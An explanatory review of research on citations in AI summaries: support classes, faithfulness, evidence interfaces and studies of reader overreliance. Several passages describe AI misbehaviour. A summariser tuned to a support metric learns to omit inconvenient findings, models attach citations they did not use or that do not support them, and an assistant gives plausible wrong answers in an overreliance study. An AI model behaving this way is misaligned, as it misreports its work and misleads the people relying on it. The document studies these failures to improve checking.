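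Long sentences are less likely to be fully supported because every detail needs evidence. Quotations fully supported 59% of claude-opus-5's claim sentences under 25 words and 28% of those with 35 words or more. For gpt-5.4, the figures were 81% and 72%. Length therefore explains only part of the difference between the models. Limiting a briefing to 12 sentences encourages long ones, so it would be better to limit the word count or attach citations to individual claims within a sentence.

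A partly supported claim needs a different remedy from an unsupported one. *SemanticCite* (Haan, 2025) sorts citations into four classes. "Supported" citations need no change. "Partially supported" ones need the missing qualification, for example when the text says that exercise guarantees a 50% cut in heart disease risk but the source reports a cut of up to 50% in some studies. The writer should remove "unsupported" claims or find another source for them, and a person should read the evidence for "uncertain" ones. A briefing system could apply these remedies before the agency head sees the text, although the judge that assigns the classes will sometimes misclassify citations.

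### Kinds of support

Even when a source fully supports a claim, the two can be related in very different ways. Sarkar, Poelitz and Kewenig (2026), in *From Binary Groundedness to Support Relations*, asked four commercial systems for the quarterly revenue of a fictional company, Acme. The company's report gave total revenue as $847.2 million. One system repeated the number, another added some of the surrounding words, and a third rounded it to "over $847 million". The fourth called it "revenue", which assumes the user meant total revenue. The report supports all four answers, but they don't all need the same scrutiny. The question "Is Acme doing well?" needs far more, because any answer depends on a standard for doing well that isn't in the report.

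Sarkar and colleagues propose labelling claims by the kind of support they have, so readers know which ones to check more closely. The labels are direct quotation, paraphrase, deduction, induction and support that depends on extra assumptions. The table applies them to possible sentences in the incident briefing.

| Kind of support | Sentence in the briefing | What the reader should check |
|---|---|---|
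| Quotation | The operator wrote that the valve "would not close" | The words around the quotation |
| Paraphrase | A valve at the northern site jammed open | Whether the new wording changes the meaning |
| Deduction | The site had three more leaks than last week | Both weekly counts |
| Induction | Older sites are having more valve trouble | How many reports, from which sites |
| Depends on an assumption | The leak was minor | Whether "minor" just means that nobody was hurt |

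This taxonomy is a proposal and has not yet been tested with readers. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that almost any inference relies on some unstated assumption, so the last category could end up including statements meant for the others. They also leave open what counts as one statement, and how to label a claim whose evidence is spread over many passages that partly disagree. Most sentences in the incident briefing would be claims of this kind.

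A simpler version already works to some extent. In *GenProve*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to attach a document number, a sentence number and one of three labels (quotation, compression or inference) to its evidence. It outperformed 14 other models overall. Models handled quotation well but inference poorly, which matters because readers can recognise a quotation unaided and would benefit most from a reliable warning about an inference.

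A system can also restrict which inferences it accepts. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a model labels the type of each inference, and code rejects all but direct and numerical ones. A numerical comparison must list each input with a quoted value and its period. Under these rules, the briefing could say that leaks rose from four to seven, but not that older sites seem to be deteriorating. This would prevent some loose generalisations, but could also exclude an early warning that an experienced inspector would want.

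### True, typical and actually used

Support means only that a passage backs up a claim, and the passage itself may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues note that an answer fully supported by a guideline can be clinically incorrect if the guideline is out of date, and that a correct answer can come with a poor quotation. The West Midlands Police report would have fully supported a claim that repeated its inflated count of Dutch officers. Only a second source, or somebody who was there, could have exposed that error.

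A supported claim may also be untypical of the records. Suppose that 400 reports mention how quickly staff responded, and 20 of them describe a fast response. The summariser could write that several sites responded quickly, cite all 20 reports and earn a perfect score on every measure, yet leave the agency head with the wrong impression. Haan lists this kind of selective citation, which ignores contrary evidence, among the common errors in academic papers. Steered summaries can have the same fault even when their quotations are accurate. To judge whether a statement is typical, the reader needs both a count and a total, such as "20 of the 400 reports that mention response times", and a way to see the other 380.

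There is also a question about whether the summariser used the passage it cites. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, distinguish a correct citation, whose document supports the statement, from a *faithful* one. A citation of document *a* for statement *s* is faithful if:

1. *a* is among the documents that the system retrieved;
2. *a* supports *s*; and
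3. *a* causally influenced the model's production of *s*.

A model asked for the capital of Germany can answer "Berlin" from its training and then cite a document that happens to agree. The citation is correct, but the model would have given the same answer without the document. Wallat and colleagues call this *post-rationalisation* and found it in up to 57% of citations in their experiment. They argue that second-pass citations are unfaithful by design, because the software chooses them after the model has finished writing. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) adds that comparing an answer with its sources cannot establish faithfulness, since faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical. The paper examines the model's internal components instead.

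Changing the sources gives a more practical test. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced a fact in the retrieved passages, usually a date, with a false one and asked the question again. If the model still gave the original fact, it must have relied on its training. This happened for 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims they could test, depending on which of six small open models they used. In two of the models, they also tried moving dates by only a few years, and the rates fell to 4.6% and 8.5%. In the four larger models, 89% to 100% of the claims that came from training still carried a citation, even though the altered passages contradicted them.

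The standard automated support check uses a small model trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It did no better than chance at separating claims based on memory from the rest. In one test, it rated the claims from memory as better supported on average, although none of the passages they cited contained the stated value. This is a serious weakness in a checker meant to catch wrong dates and numbers. Zhang's judge was a much larger model and agreed well with people, but a buyer should still test any checker on *seeded errors*, which are known mistakes placed in a test summary.

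How much faithfulness matters depends on how the reader uses the citation. A reader who finds that the passage establishes the claim has what they need, however the model arrived at the wording. The harm comes when readers don't read the passage, or lack the expertise to judge it, and take the link as a sign that the summary came from the records. For the incident briefing, the risk probably lies mostly in background facts. No model could have learned this week's private reports in training, but it may have learned the usual pressure limit for a valve and could state that instead of the unusual limit in the report. The agency can use Abbas's method to test for this by changing a few such figures in a test set and checking whether the briefing changes with them.

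None of these tests would detect that a summary had left out the 150 near misses. Every formula above counts only citations or claim sentences that are already in the text, so an omission can't lower a score and may raise it. Suppose a briefing has 12 claim sentences, and all are fully supported except the one describing the near misses. Its certified claim rate is 11 out of 12, or 92%, and deleting that sentence raises the rate to 100%. A pattern spread over 150 reports is especially vulnerable to omission because no single quotation can establish it. A vendor that trained its summariser to maximise the certified claim rate could therefore teach it to leave out this kind of finding.

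Claims of absence are a related problem. The sentence "no serious incidents occurred this week" might be the most important in the briefing, but no passage in any one report could support it. Zhang and colleagues excluded statements that the system had found nothing, so their rates don't cover such cases. The evidence for an absence is a search of all 5,000 reports. The agency head would need to know what the software searched for and which reports it could not read to assess that evidence.

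## Displaying the evidence so that a check is quick

Even when a citation fully supports a claim, readers who want to check it have to open the source, find the passage and compare it with the claim. Several research groups have built interfaces that shorten these steps, though few have measured whether readers then catch more errors.

### The cost of a check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against what they expect to gain. They give no formula, but a simple version would be that a reader checks a claim when

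*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the reader's estimate of the chance that the claim is wrong, *d* is the chance that a check would reveal the error, *L* is the cost of acting on the error, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the agency head thinks that one claim in 50 is wrong, that acting on a wrong one would waste an hour, and that a check always reveals an error. A check is then worth 72 seconds of their time. They wouldn't search a long report for five minutes, but they might spend ten seconds on a highlighted sentence. If they thought only one claim in 1,000 was wrong, a check would be worth less than four seconds, and hardly any layout would make checking quick enough. A better layout mostly lowers *c*, so it does little for a reader who trusts the summary completely.

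Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route went through a wall.

On the largest mazes, which were hard to solve unaided, the highlighted route reduced overreliance. It made no detectable difference on small and medium mazes. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but took longer to follow, and they worked no better than no explanation. Raising the reward for each correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance, as expected if people take *L* into account.

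These results may show why explanations have often disappointed. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with an AI more often whether or not it was right, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) calls the wider evidence conflicting. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that in many earlier experiments, checking the explanation took about as much effort as doing the task. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation helps only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer, and that most tasks don't allow easy verification.

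Errors in a maze solution are unusually easy to spot, because anyone can see that a line crosses a wall. A passage from an incident report may need expert knowledge to interpret, or may look right but support only part of the claim. In the terms above, *d* was close to 1 for the mazes and will often be lower for a briefing.

### Footnotes, links and excerpts

The table shows what the agency head would have to do to check a sentence in the incident briefing under six layouts.

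| Layout | What the reader does |
|---|---|
| Footnote to a whole document | Finds the report, opens it and searches for the relevant passage |
| Link to a highlighted passage | Clicks, then reads the passage in the report |
| Excerpt on hover | Holds the cursor over the sentence and reads the excerpt |
| Phrase-level links | Points at the doubtful words and reads the words they came from |
| Claim-by-claim evidence panel | Selects a claim and reads the evidence listed beside it |
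| Evidence that unfolds in stages | Sees how many passages agree or disagree, then opens as many as needed |

The first four save progressively more searching. The last two are slower when a single passage settles the matter, but they should save effort when the evidence is scattered or mixed.

*Verifiable Summarization of Electronic Health Records Using Large Language Models* (Verma, Alsentzer and colleagues, 2025) used the footnote layout. Its summaries of heart-failure patients' histories ended with a list of source notes, identified by type and date. Eight physicians answered 19 questions about each of eight patients, alternating between the record alone and the record plus a summary. They took 9.45 minutes per patient with the summary and 10.30 without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Accuracy was also similar, at 86.7% with the summary and 88.1% without it.

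When the physicians had a summary, they answered 69.5% of the questions without consulting the record. This seems to have done no harm, since their accuracy was 88.0% when they used the summary. But the experiment did not include seeded errors, so it can't show whether the physicians would have caught a serious mistake. Every summary had references, so it also can't show what the references contributed. The physicians said they valued the references, but one suggestion was to display them on hover, to avoid scrolling to the bottom each time.

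How much the physicians relied on the summary depended on the question. They used it alone for 82.7% of questions about past heart procedures, but for only 27.6% of those about reasons not to prescribe ACE inhibitors, a common class of heart drug. Verma and colleagues suggest that people find it easier to confirm that something is in a summary than to trust that something missing from the summary is also missing from the record. A link can't do much to speed up checking that something is missing from the record.

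The click-to-inspect interface from Parambath and colleagues scrolls the source note to the best-matching sentence and highlights it, so readers don't have to search the document. To find the match, the software converts each sentence into a list of numbers representing its meaning and picks the source sentence whose numbers are most similar. It classifies a match as "verified" if the similarity score is at least 0.70, a threshold the team chose by having clinicians review examples.

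A source sentence can resemble a summary sentence without supporting it. "The valve closed fully" and "the valve did not close fully" use nearly the same words but have opposite meanings, so a similarity score could class a reversed claim as verified. The interface also shows only one source sentence, even if the summary sentence combines information from several. The clinicians rated its usability at 86.25 out of 100, but Parambath and colleagues did not measure how long checks took or whether anyone noticed errors.

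Putting the evidence beside the answer changes where people look for it. *HANSEL* (2026) tested an interface that displays evidence next to the answers of a web agent, an AI system that browses websites for its user. In trials that ended with a correct answer, participants finished checking without leaving the interface in 23 of 46 trials with the evidence displayed, compared with 2 of 42 without it. In the other 23 trials with evidence displayed, participants still left the interface, so an excerpt should come with a way to reach the full source.

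### Links between phrases

The most striking improvement in error detection comes from *Traceable Text* (Kambhamettu, Flores and Head, 2024), which introduced links between individual phrases in an AI summary and its source. The interface shows the two texts side by side, and when the reader points at a highlighted phrase in either one, the matching words in the other light up. To create the links, GPT-4 writes the summary, divides it into small claims, and matches each claim to a source passage.

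An invented phrase may either have no highlight, because the model found no matching passage, or link to a passage that contradicts it. In one example, the summary reported that a doctor had requested blood pressure tests, but the linked passage described the patient's blood pressure as stable and said to continue the current treatment.

Kambhamettu and colleagues recruited 21 people, most from a hospital's patient and family advisory council, and 20 completed the study. They answered questions about medical notes of around 300 words, with the phrase links available for half of the questions. In the first phase, the summaries contained real GPT-4 errors, and participants had to notice that the summary and note disagreed to answer correctly. They answered 5 of 40 questions correctly without links (12.5%) and 28 of 40 with them (70%). They also answered faster with links, averaging 1.8 minutes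 instead of 2.9. When the summaries had no errors, accuracy was 75% without links and 90% with them, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The 12.5% is surprising because the notes were short enough to read in a minute or two. Access to the source was evidently not enough for participants to catch the errors. They were about equally confident with and without the links, so those who missed the errors had little idea that they were doing worse.

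The agency head would probably see a smaller benefit. Each question in the study drew attention to an error in the summary, whereas someone reading a briefing has to decide what to check. The notes were also single short documents. Some links were also flawed, with medical experts judging 129 of 159 completely correct, 18 slightly off in meaning and 12 incorrect. Kambhamettu and colleagues warn that a bad link could make a reader overestimate how well the source supports a claim, and that easy links might discourage people from reading the whole source.

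### A panel of evidence for each claim

PaperTrail, a research tool for answering questions about scientific papers, breaks both the AI's answer and the papers into separate claims and matches them. When the reader selects a claim in the answer, a side panel highlights the matching claim from a paper, along with its evidence. The panel also lists relevant claims that the answer left out, and a bar shows how many the answer included.

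*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) compared its tool with a simpler interface in which clicking a highlighted sentence displayed the source text. The 26 participants, all researchers or research engineers at NASA, used both interfaces in random order. They edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words, one comparing four papers on Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against likely criticism. The suggested time was 20 minutes per draft.

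| Average | Simpler interface | PaperTrail | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the AI (1 to 7) | 4.22 | 3.68 | Yes |
| Reliance on the draft (0 to 1) | 0.73 | 0.75 | No |
| Confidence in own edits and final text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability rating | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Clicks on evidence features | 8.3 | 12.5 | No |

Participants trusted the AI less after using PaperTrail, but they kept about as much of its text. The simpler interface already linked sentences to source passages, so the experiment tested what claim-level detail adds to those links, not to an uncited summary.

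Martin-Boyle and colleagues offer three explanations for the gap between trust and behaviour. Learning a complicated interface may have taken attention away from editing. The similar workload ratings count somewhat against this, but the lower usability rating and the participants' comments support it. One participant found the screen cluttered on a small laptop, and the nested windows showed only a line or two at a time. New questions also took about 90 seconds to process, although answers to prepared questions appeared immediately. More than half of the participants mentioned time pressure. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint".

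Another possibility is that participants distrusted the AI but trusted PaperTrail to warn them about problems, and left text alone because the panel showed no reason to change it. The researchers can't test this because they didn't measure trust in the interface separately.

Their third suggestion is that the panel reassured some people and alarmed others, so that the effects cancelled out. The averages can't show whether this happened, but the spread of the scores gives some indication. The standard deviation hardly changed between the interfaces for trust (1.22 and 1.24), but it rose from 0.21 to 0.29 for reliance and from 6 to 15 for clicks. With only 26 participants, this is weak evidence that people differed more in what they did with PaperTrail than in how they felt about the AI.

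The fall in trust is also hard to interpret. The questionnaire was about the AI model, but Martin-Boyle and colleagues acknowledge that participants may not have separated the model from the interface. Trust and usability ratings were strongly correlated in both conditions, so some of the lost trust may reflect annoyance with a slow, crowded screen.

### Whether editing measures reliance

The study's measure of reliance is based on edit distance, the smallest number of words that someone would have to add, delete or replace to turn one text into another:

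Reliance = 1 − (edit distance between draft and final text ÷ number of words in the longer text)

The calculation ignores common words such as "the" and treats different forms of a word as the same. An unedited draft scores 1, and a completely rewritten one scores close to 0.

This score measures how much people edited, as Martin-Boyle and colleagues intended, but it is a poor guide to whether they judged well. Suppose a draft has 150 words, not counting common ones. Changing "increases" to "reduces" could correct its main error, yet the score would still be 149/150, or 0.993. Somebody who rewrote every sentence in their own style but kept the error would get a much lower score. Readers who checked every claim and found nothing wrong would leave the text alone and appear to rely on it completely.

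At least one participant made no edits but used the time to ask questions and verify the answers, which the formula would count as full reliance. The researchers did not assess the quality of the final texts, so the unchanged average does not show whether PaperTrail helped anyone correct a mistake. A test with deliberately planted errors would answer that question more directly, because researchers could count how many each participant removed.

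### Evidence that unfolds in stages

A reader may need less detail at first and more later. *Attribution Gradients* (Kambhamettu, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) presents an interface that starts with an ordinary cited answer. The reader can click a sentence to divide it into claims, then select a claim to see coloured bars showing how many passages support or contradict it, and how many of those report evidence first-hand or cite another source for it. The reader can then open the excerpts, see each one in the original paper with a short explanation, and follow a second-hand excerpt to the paper it cites.

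Incident reports often contain second-hand evidence. If a site manager writes that a contractor had tested a valve, the report is evidence that the manager said so. The contractor's test record is better evidence that the test happened.

In the evaluation, 15 students with experience of academic reading spent ten minutes examining the evidence for one claim with the staged interface, and ten minutes on another with a chatbot that could answer questions about the same papers. They then rewrote each claim from memory. A grader who didn't know which interface they had used gave an average overall grade of 4.00 to claims studied with the staged interface and 2.87 to those studied with the chatbot. The average grades for factual correctness were 4.13 and 3.07.

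Participants also remembered more of the evidence after using the staged interface, scoring 51.3% on a recall test compared with 17.3% after using the chatbot. The test favoured the staged interface because its questions came from the evidence that interface displayed. Still, participants using the staged interface did more than read excerpts. They opened a passage in its source a median of 20 times in ten minutes, while chatbot users opened a median of two papers. One chatbot user spent six and a half of the ten minutes reading a single results section.

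These results look much better than PaperTrail's, although both tools divide answers into claims and place evidence next to them. Part of the reason may be that *Attribution Gradients* reveals evidence gradually, but the tasks also differed. Its participants only had to examine one claim, while PaperTrail's had to finish a piece of writing, so checking took time away from their main task. An analyst who checks the briefing before it goes out is closer to the *Attribution Gradients* participants, and would probably get more from a detailed interface than an agency head who, like PaperTrail's participants, has to fit checking around other work.

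Staged evidence has its own sources of error. An independent reviewer agreed with every "contradicts" label in the study, but judged that original data or results appeared in only 36.4% of the passages labelled as first-hand support. The bars counted only evidence from papers that the answer cited, so a biased choice of papers would bias the count. The system was too slow for existing search products, but this matters less for a weekly briefing, because software can prepare the evidence overnight.

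### Choices for the designer

A designer has to decide how much text each link covers. The summary sentence "A valve at the northern site jammed open and released 40 litres" contains a place, a fault and a quantity, and any of them could be wrong. If one link covers the whole sentence, a reader who sees the valve and the site in the quoted source may not notice that the quotation doesn't mention 40 litres. If each phrase has its own link, the quantity would be left unhighlighted or linked to a different figure.

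Finer links take more work to get right. In *Traceable Text*, experts needed 10 to 25 minutes to check and correct a 150-word summary and its links. At that rate, an analyst would need 16 to 40 minutes for a 240-word briefing, which seems manageable once a week. However, this assumes that a few short passages support each claim, which would not be true of a sentence about the 150 near misses.

The amount of context around a quotation matters too. Alt, Hirsch and colleagues (2026), in *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification*, asked five computer science students to judge 100 claims under two conditions. The students either received a fixed set of evidence sentences chosen by a model or saw sentences one at a time, most useful first, and stopped when they had enough. They judged 94% of claims correctly with the ranked sentences and 74% with the fixed set, and read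 an average of 2.48 sentences instead of 3.85.

Almost all of the difference came from claims the students couldn't decide, which made up 23% with the fixed set and 5% with the ranked one. The fixed set often lacked a necessary sentence, and the students had no way to ask for another. Five students are too few to establish the size of the benefit, but the result favours a short excerpt that the reader can extend. The incident briefing could show the supporting sentence with the sentences before and after it, and open the full report with one more click. The ranking worked much less well for claims that needed three or more sentences of evidence, so a designer shouldn't assume the first excerpt will be enough.

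Showing more evidence on the screen also adds clutter. Parambath's clinicians liked having no citation markers or confidence scores in the text, while PaperTrail's users struggled with too many panels. As a compromise, *Traceable Text* lightly shades linked phrases in the summary and hides the shading in the source until the reader asks for it. If links are invisible, readers can't tell which sentences have evidence, so at least the unsupported ones should look different. Arrangement also matters when there are many source documents. Guided spatial layouts raised checking accuracy by 36.0% in *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026).

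Finally, the interface can suggest which claims to check first. Based on the inequality at the start of this section, it should prioritize claims that are likely to be wrong, would have serious consequences if wrong, and are quick to check. For example, a claim that a new valve caused leaks at five sites should rank above one giving the number of reports received. Inferences and partly supported claims would also rank high.

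A clear, accurate warning can have a large effect. In one of the maze experiments, the AI's route turned blue after it crossed a wall. The 15 people who saw this version accepted none of the AI's wrong suggestions. But the software had exact information about where the AI had gone wrong, which no summariser's checker will reliably have. If the checker misses an error, the reader may assume the unmarked claim is safe.

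The agency can measure that risk before relying on the marks. In *U-Lens* (2026), participants had five "verification credits" for each AI answer and chose which parts to check. The agency could adapt this test by planting errors in old briefings, giving readers a similar limit, and comparing how many errors they find with and without the marks. In live use, the interface could also pick one unmarked claim at random each week for an analyst to check, which would give the agency some chance of finding errors the marks miss.

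## How visible citations change what readers believe

A citation can influence a reader who never opens it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users for *When Should I Trust This?*, and one said that a link "makes it seem like they actually went in and did research". Citations will make wrong statements more convincing if most readers react this way, but less convincing if enough readers open the sources and find the mistakes. Experiments have found evidence for both effects, partly because researchers have measured different things.

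### Two rates to keep apart

An experiment can show that a feature makes people more accurate on average while hiding the fact that they now catch fewer of the AI's mistakes. To see both effects, researchers ask people for an answer before showing them the AI's, then let them change it. Two rates matter:

- **Uptake** = cases where the reader switched to the AI's correct answer ÷ all cases where the reader started wrong and the AI was right
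- **Resistance** = cases where the reader kept a correct answer ÷ all cases where the reader started right and the AI was wrong

Researchers call these *relative AI reliance* and *relative self-reliance*. An ideal reader would score 100% on both. The review *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes them as one of three main approaches to measuring reliance, and notes that there is little research on how well any of the three holds up across fields.

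Suppose a reader judges 100 claims. On 20 of them the reader starts out wrong and the AI is right, and on 5 the reader starts out right and the AI is wrong. With a new feature, the reader adopts the AI's correct answers 80% of the time instead of 50%, which gains six correct answers. But the reader also keeps their own correct answers only 20% of the time instead of 80% when the AI is wrong, which loses three. The reader is more accurate overall, but now gives up four out of five correct answers when the AI is wrong.

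Such trade-offs also occur without citations. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples led to higher uptake than explanations based on the features behind the AI's advice. They also led to lower resistance than no explanation, by somewhere between 1% and 25%.

### Evidence that sources correct mistakes

*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence that sources help people reject wrong answers. Kim and colleagues gave 308 American adults eight two-option questions each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. They chose questions that most people in a pilot got wrong. A fictional AI called Theta answered every question and was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or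 neither. Because Kim and colleagues didn't collect initial answers, they measured how often people agreed with Theta rather than measuring uptake and resistance.

| Agreement with Theta | No sources | Sources |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer, no explanation | 67.2% | 73.4% |
| Wrong answer, no explanation | 78.2% | 68.2% |
| Correct answer, with explanation | 78.2% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer, with explanation | 82.8% | 76.9% |

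When Theta's answers had no explanations, adding sources made people agree less with wrong answers and more with correct ones. If the links had only reassured people, agreement with both would have risen. The benefit was smaller when the answers also included explanations, which is probably the closer comparison for a briefing, since briefings tend to include plausible detail.

Sources also made people more confident, including when Theta's answer was wrong. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, although only 31.8% of those final answers were correct. Across all of Theta's unexplained answers, sources raised accuracy from 44.5% to 52.6% and confidence from 4.7 to 5.5. Accuracy with sources was still close to chance, so participants were much more confident than their accuracy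 justified.

Most participants (189 of 308) never clicked a source link, while 45 clicked on every question that had them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. Clicking wasn't randomised, so part of this gap may exist because more careful people click more. Participants clicked on about a quarter of the wrong answers that had sources. If clicking caused the whole gap, that rate would raise their accuracy on those questions by 3.2 percentage points. At the 1% rate in Pew's browsing data, the increase would be about 0.1 points.

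When Theta was wrong, people who were given no sources answered correctly 19.5% of the time. Those who were given sources but ignored them did slightly better, so there is no sign that unopened links made people accept more wrong answers. In this experiment, the reassurance of having sources seems to have affected people's confidence more than their answers.

People also agreed less often with wrong answers when they could see a contradiction without clicking. Three of Theta's 12 wrong explanations contradicted themselves. The one about Brazil answered "yes" and then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which puts about half of the continent's people in Brazil. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the self-contradictory answers and 83.3% of the consistent wrong ones. Kim and colleagues did not choose which questions would have contradictions, so differences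 between the questions may explain some of the gap.

*Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) found a similar result with a different kind of citation, which opens a floating window showing the steps and results behind a claim about data. In two online experiments, people rated correct claims as more accurate and incorrect claims as less accurate with these citations than with no explanation. They also rated incorrect claims as less accurate with the citations than when shown the computer code, presumably because the window was easier to understand.

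Kim's experiment probably favoured sources, because all the links were real, relevant and mostly accurate, and because Theta was wrong far more often than a usable summariser would be. Based on the figures in the table, sources alone give higher average accuracy than sources with an explanation only if the AI is right less than about 57% of the time. A usable summariser should be well above that. An agency that chose its display by average accuracy would therefore keep the explanations, and its readers would accept more of the summariser's errors than they would with sources alone.

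### Evidence that citations reassure

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The answers had zero, one or five citations. Some participants received random citations, taken from the results for other people's questions.

Ding and colleagues conclude that citations increase trust even when they are random. Average trust in their study was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, though the difference between one and five was not statistically significant. In a regression, a citation raised trust by 0.39 points. If the citation was random, the gain was 0.27 points smaller, or about 0.13.

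That conclusion is less surprising given how the citations were displayed. Each appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the web address. They did so for only 193 of 1,976 cited answers, just under 10%. For the rest, a random citation looked identical to a relevant one, so it should have had the same effect. This also makes the 0.27-point penalty hard to explain. Answers whose random citations people checked had an average trust rating of 7.55, around 0.6 points below the average for cited answers. If people checked a tenth of the random citations, that would lower the group's average by only about 0.06. Much of the penalty may come from chance differences between the groups, especially since the analysis treats each person's ten ratings as independent.

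Trust was lower when people checked citations, as in Yazan's experiment. Ding and colleagues had predicted this, reasoning that trusting someone means you stop monitoring them. Their data can't show whether doubt led people to check or checking made them doubtful, but people's trust in later answers didn't fall after they had looked at a random citation, which favours the first explanation. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* also found that people who used the underlying evidence more reported relying less on the AI, while those who used its explanations more reported relying on it more.

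Larger studies also suggest that people like citations whatever their quality. In a US experiment, *Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025), links and citations raised trust even when they were incorrect or invented. In *Search Arena* (2025), people compared pairs of AI search answers and preferred those with more citations. A company that trains its model on such preferences has an incentive to add citations whether or not they support the answer.

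PaperTrail's users trusted the AI less but kept just as much of its text, so higher trust may not change what people do either. The increase in trust in Ding's experiment was also modest, about a sixth of a standard deviation. These studies show that citations make answers more appealing, but they can't show how many extra errors people accept as a result.

### Physicians who had to read the citations

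Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, directly measured how often physicians accepted or resisted an AI system's answers. They recruited 46 physicians in dermatology from 21 countries to test CORA, which searches guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and cites passages. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions, for a total of 736 decisions. The physicians first answered alone, then saw CORA's answer and its cited passages, with the relevant sentences highlighted. They had to rate whether each passage supported CORA's answer before they could keep or change their own.

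The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 correct ones to wrong ones. Overall uptake was 64.3% and resistance was 64.6%. The counts imply that CORA was right in 87.5% of the decisions, so the physicians would have scored higher by accepting all its suggestions. Average accuracy is therefore a poor measure of whether people are exercising judgement.

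Both rates differed sharply depending on whether the physician thought a citation supported CORA's answer.

| | At least one citation judged supportive | None judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Uptake: physician wrong, CORA right | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
| Resistance: physician right, CORA wrong | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

When physicians saw a wrong answer with citations, they gave up their own correct answer in 15 of 23 cases, compared with 2 of 25 without citations. Chanda and colleagues think the citations made wrong answers look well founded. A cited passage could be about the right disease and drug without containing the fact needed to settle the question.

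The resistance figures come from only 48 decisions, and the 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% rate is wide, from 17% to 53%. Even so, chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap between the columns.

A bigger problem is that perceived support wasn't randomised. The physicians rated the citations after seeing CORA's answer, and those already unsure of their own answer might have been more likely both to see support and to switch. In that case, the rating would partly be a result of being persuaded rather than the cause. There was also no group that saw CORA's answers without citations. The physicians might have switched to a wrong answer just as often without them, or changed some answers simply because they had a second look.

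Some extra deference was also reasonable, because CORA was right on 92.9% of questions where most raters saw support and 65.8% of the others. Perceived support was therefore a useful but imperfect signal, and anyone who used it would have higher uptake and lower resistance when it was present. In the table, changing diagnoses in response to supported advice produced 93 corrections and 15 new errors. Whether that is a good trade depends on how much worse it is to abandon a correct diagnosis than to miss a chance to fix a wrong one.

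The study required physicians to rate the passages, which most people would never have looked at in ordinary reading. This makes the result more worrying, because physicians with the relevant expertise had to judge the relevant text and still accepted some wrong answers. The agency head could likewise open the link behind an unproven claim about a new valve and become more convinced of it.

### First impressions and a good track record

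Besides their interviews, Warren and colleagues ran an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each person saw a screenshot of one correct or wrong chatbot answer about gardening, mathematics or medicine. The wrong medical answer, for instance, gave a starting dose five times too high for a blood pressure drug. The answer appeared alone, with source icons, with one of several confidence indicators, or with source icons plus confident or doubtful wording.

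The indicators had little effect. Answers with source icons were rated most accurate on average, at 3.79 out of 5, but no two displays differed significantly. Small differences in trust disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct. Because nobody could open a source, this is a fair test of whether merely seeing one reassures people, and it suggests that the effect on a first impression is small. But participants had no decision to make, so the experiment provides little evidence of what they would have done with the answer.

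Participants were also bad at spotting the errors. Those who saw a confidence indicator rated correct answers 3.77 for accuracy and wrong ones 3.62. They also rated high-confidence answers 3.77 and low-confidence ones 3.62, although the researchers had assigned the confidence levels regardless of whether the answers were correct. The arbitrary label therefore affected ratings about as much as the answer's actual correctness did.

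A single screenshot can't show how people respond to an assistant after weeks of reliable answers. *Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) studied the effect of earlier reliability on a small scale. In three rounds, 917 people answered questions about short news and history videos. Some had only the videos, some also had a helpful AI assistant, and some had an assistant that was helpful for two rounds and then gave plausible but wrong answers in the third. The assistant gave no citations, but the videos were on the same screen.

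In the third round with the deceptive assistant, people did not watch the relevant part of the video for 45% of questions about the shorter videos and 60% of those about the longer ones. Their accuracy on these questions was around 20%. When they did watch it, their accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower than that of people who had no AI. The gap in accuracy between watching and not watching is very large, though it may partly reflect who chose to watch.

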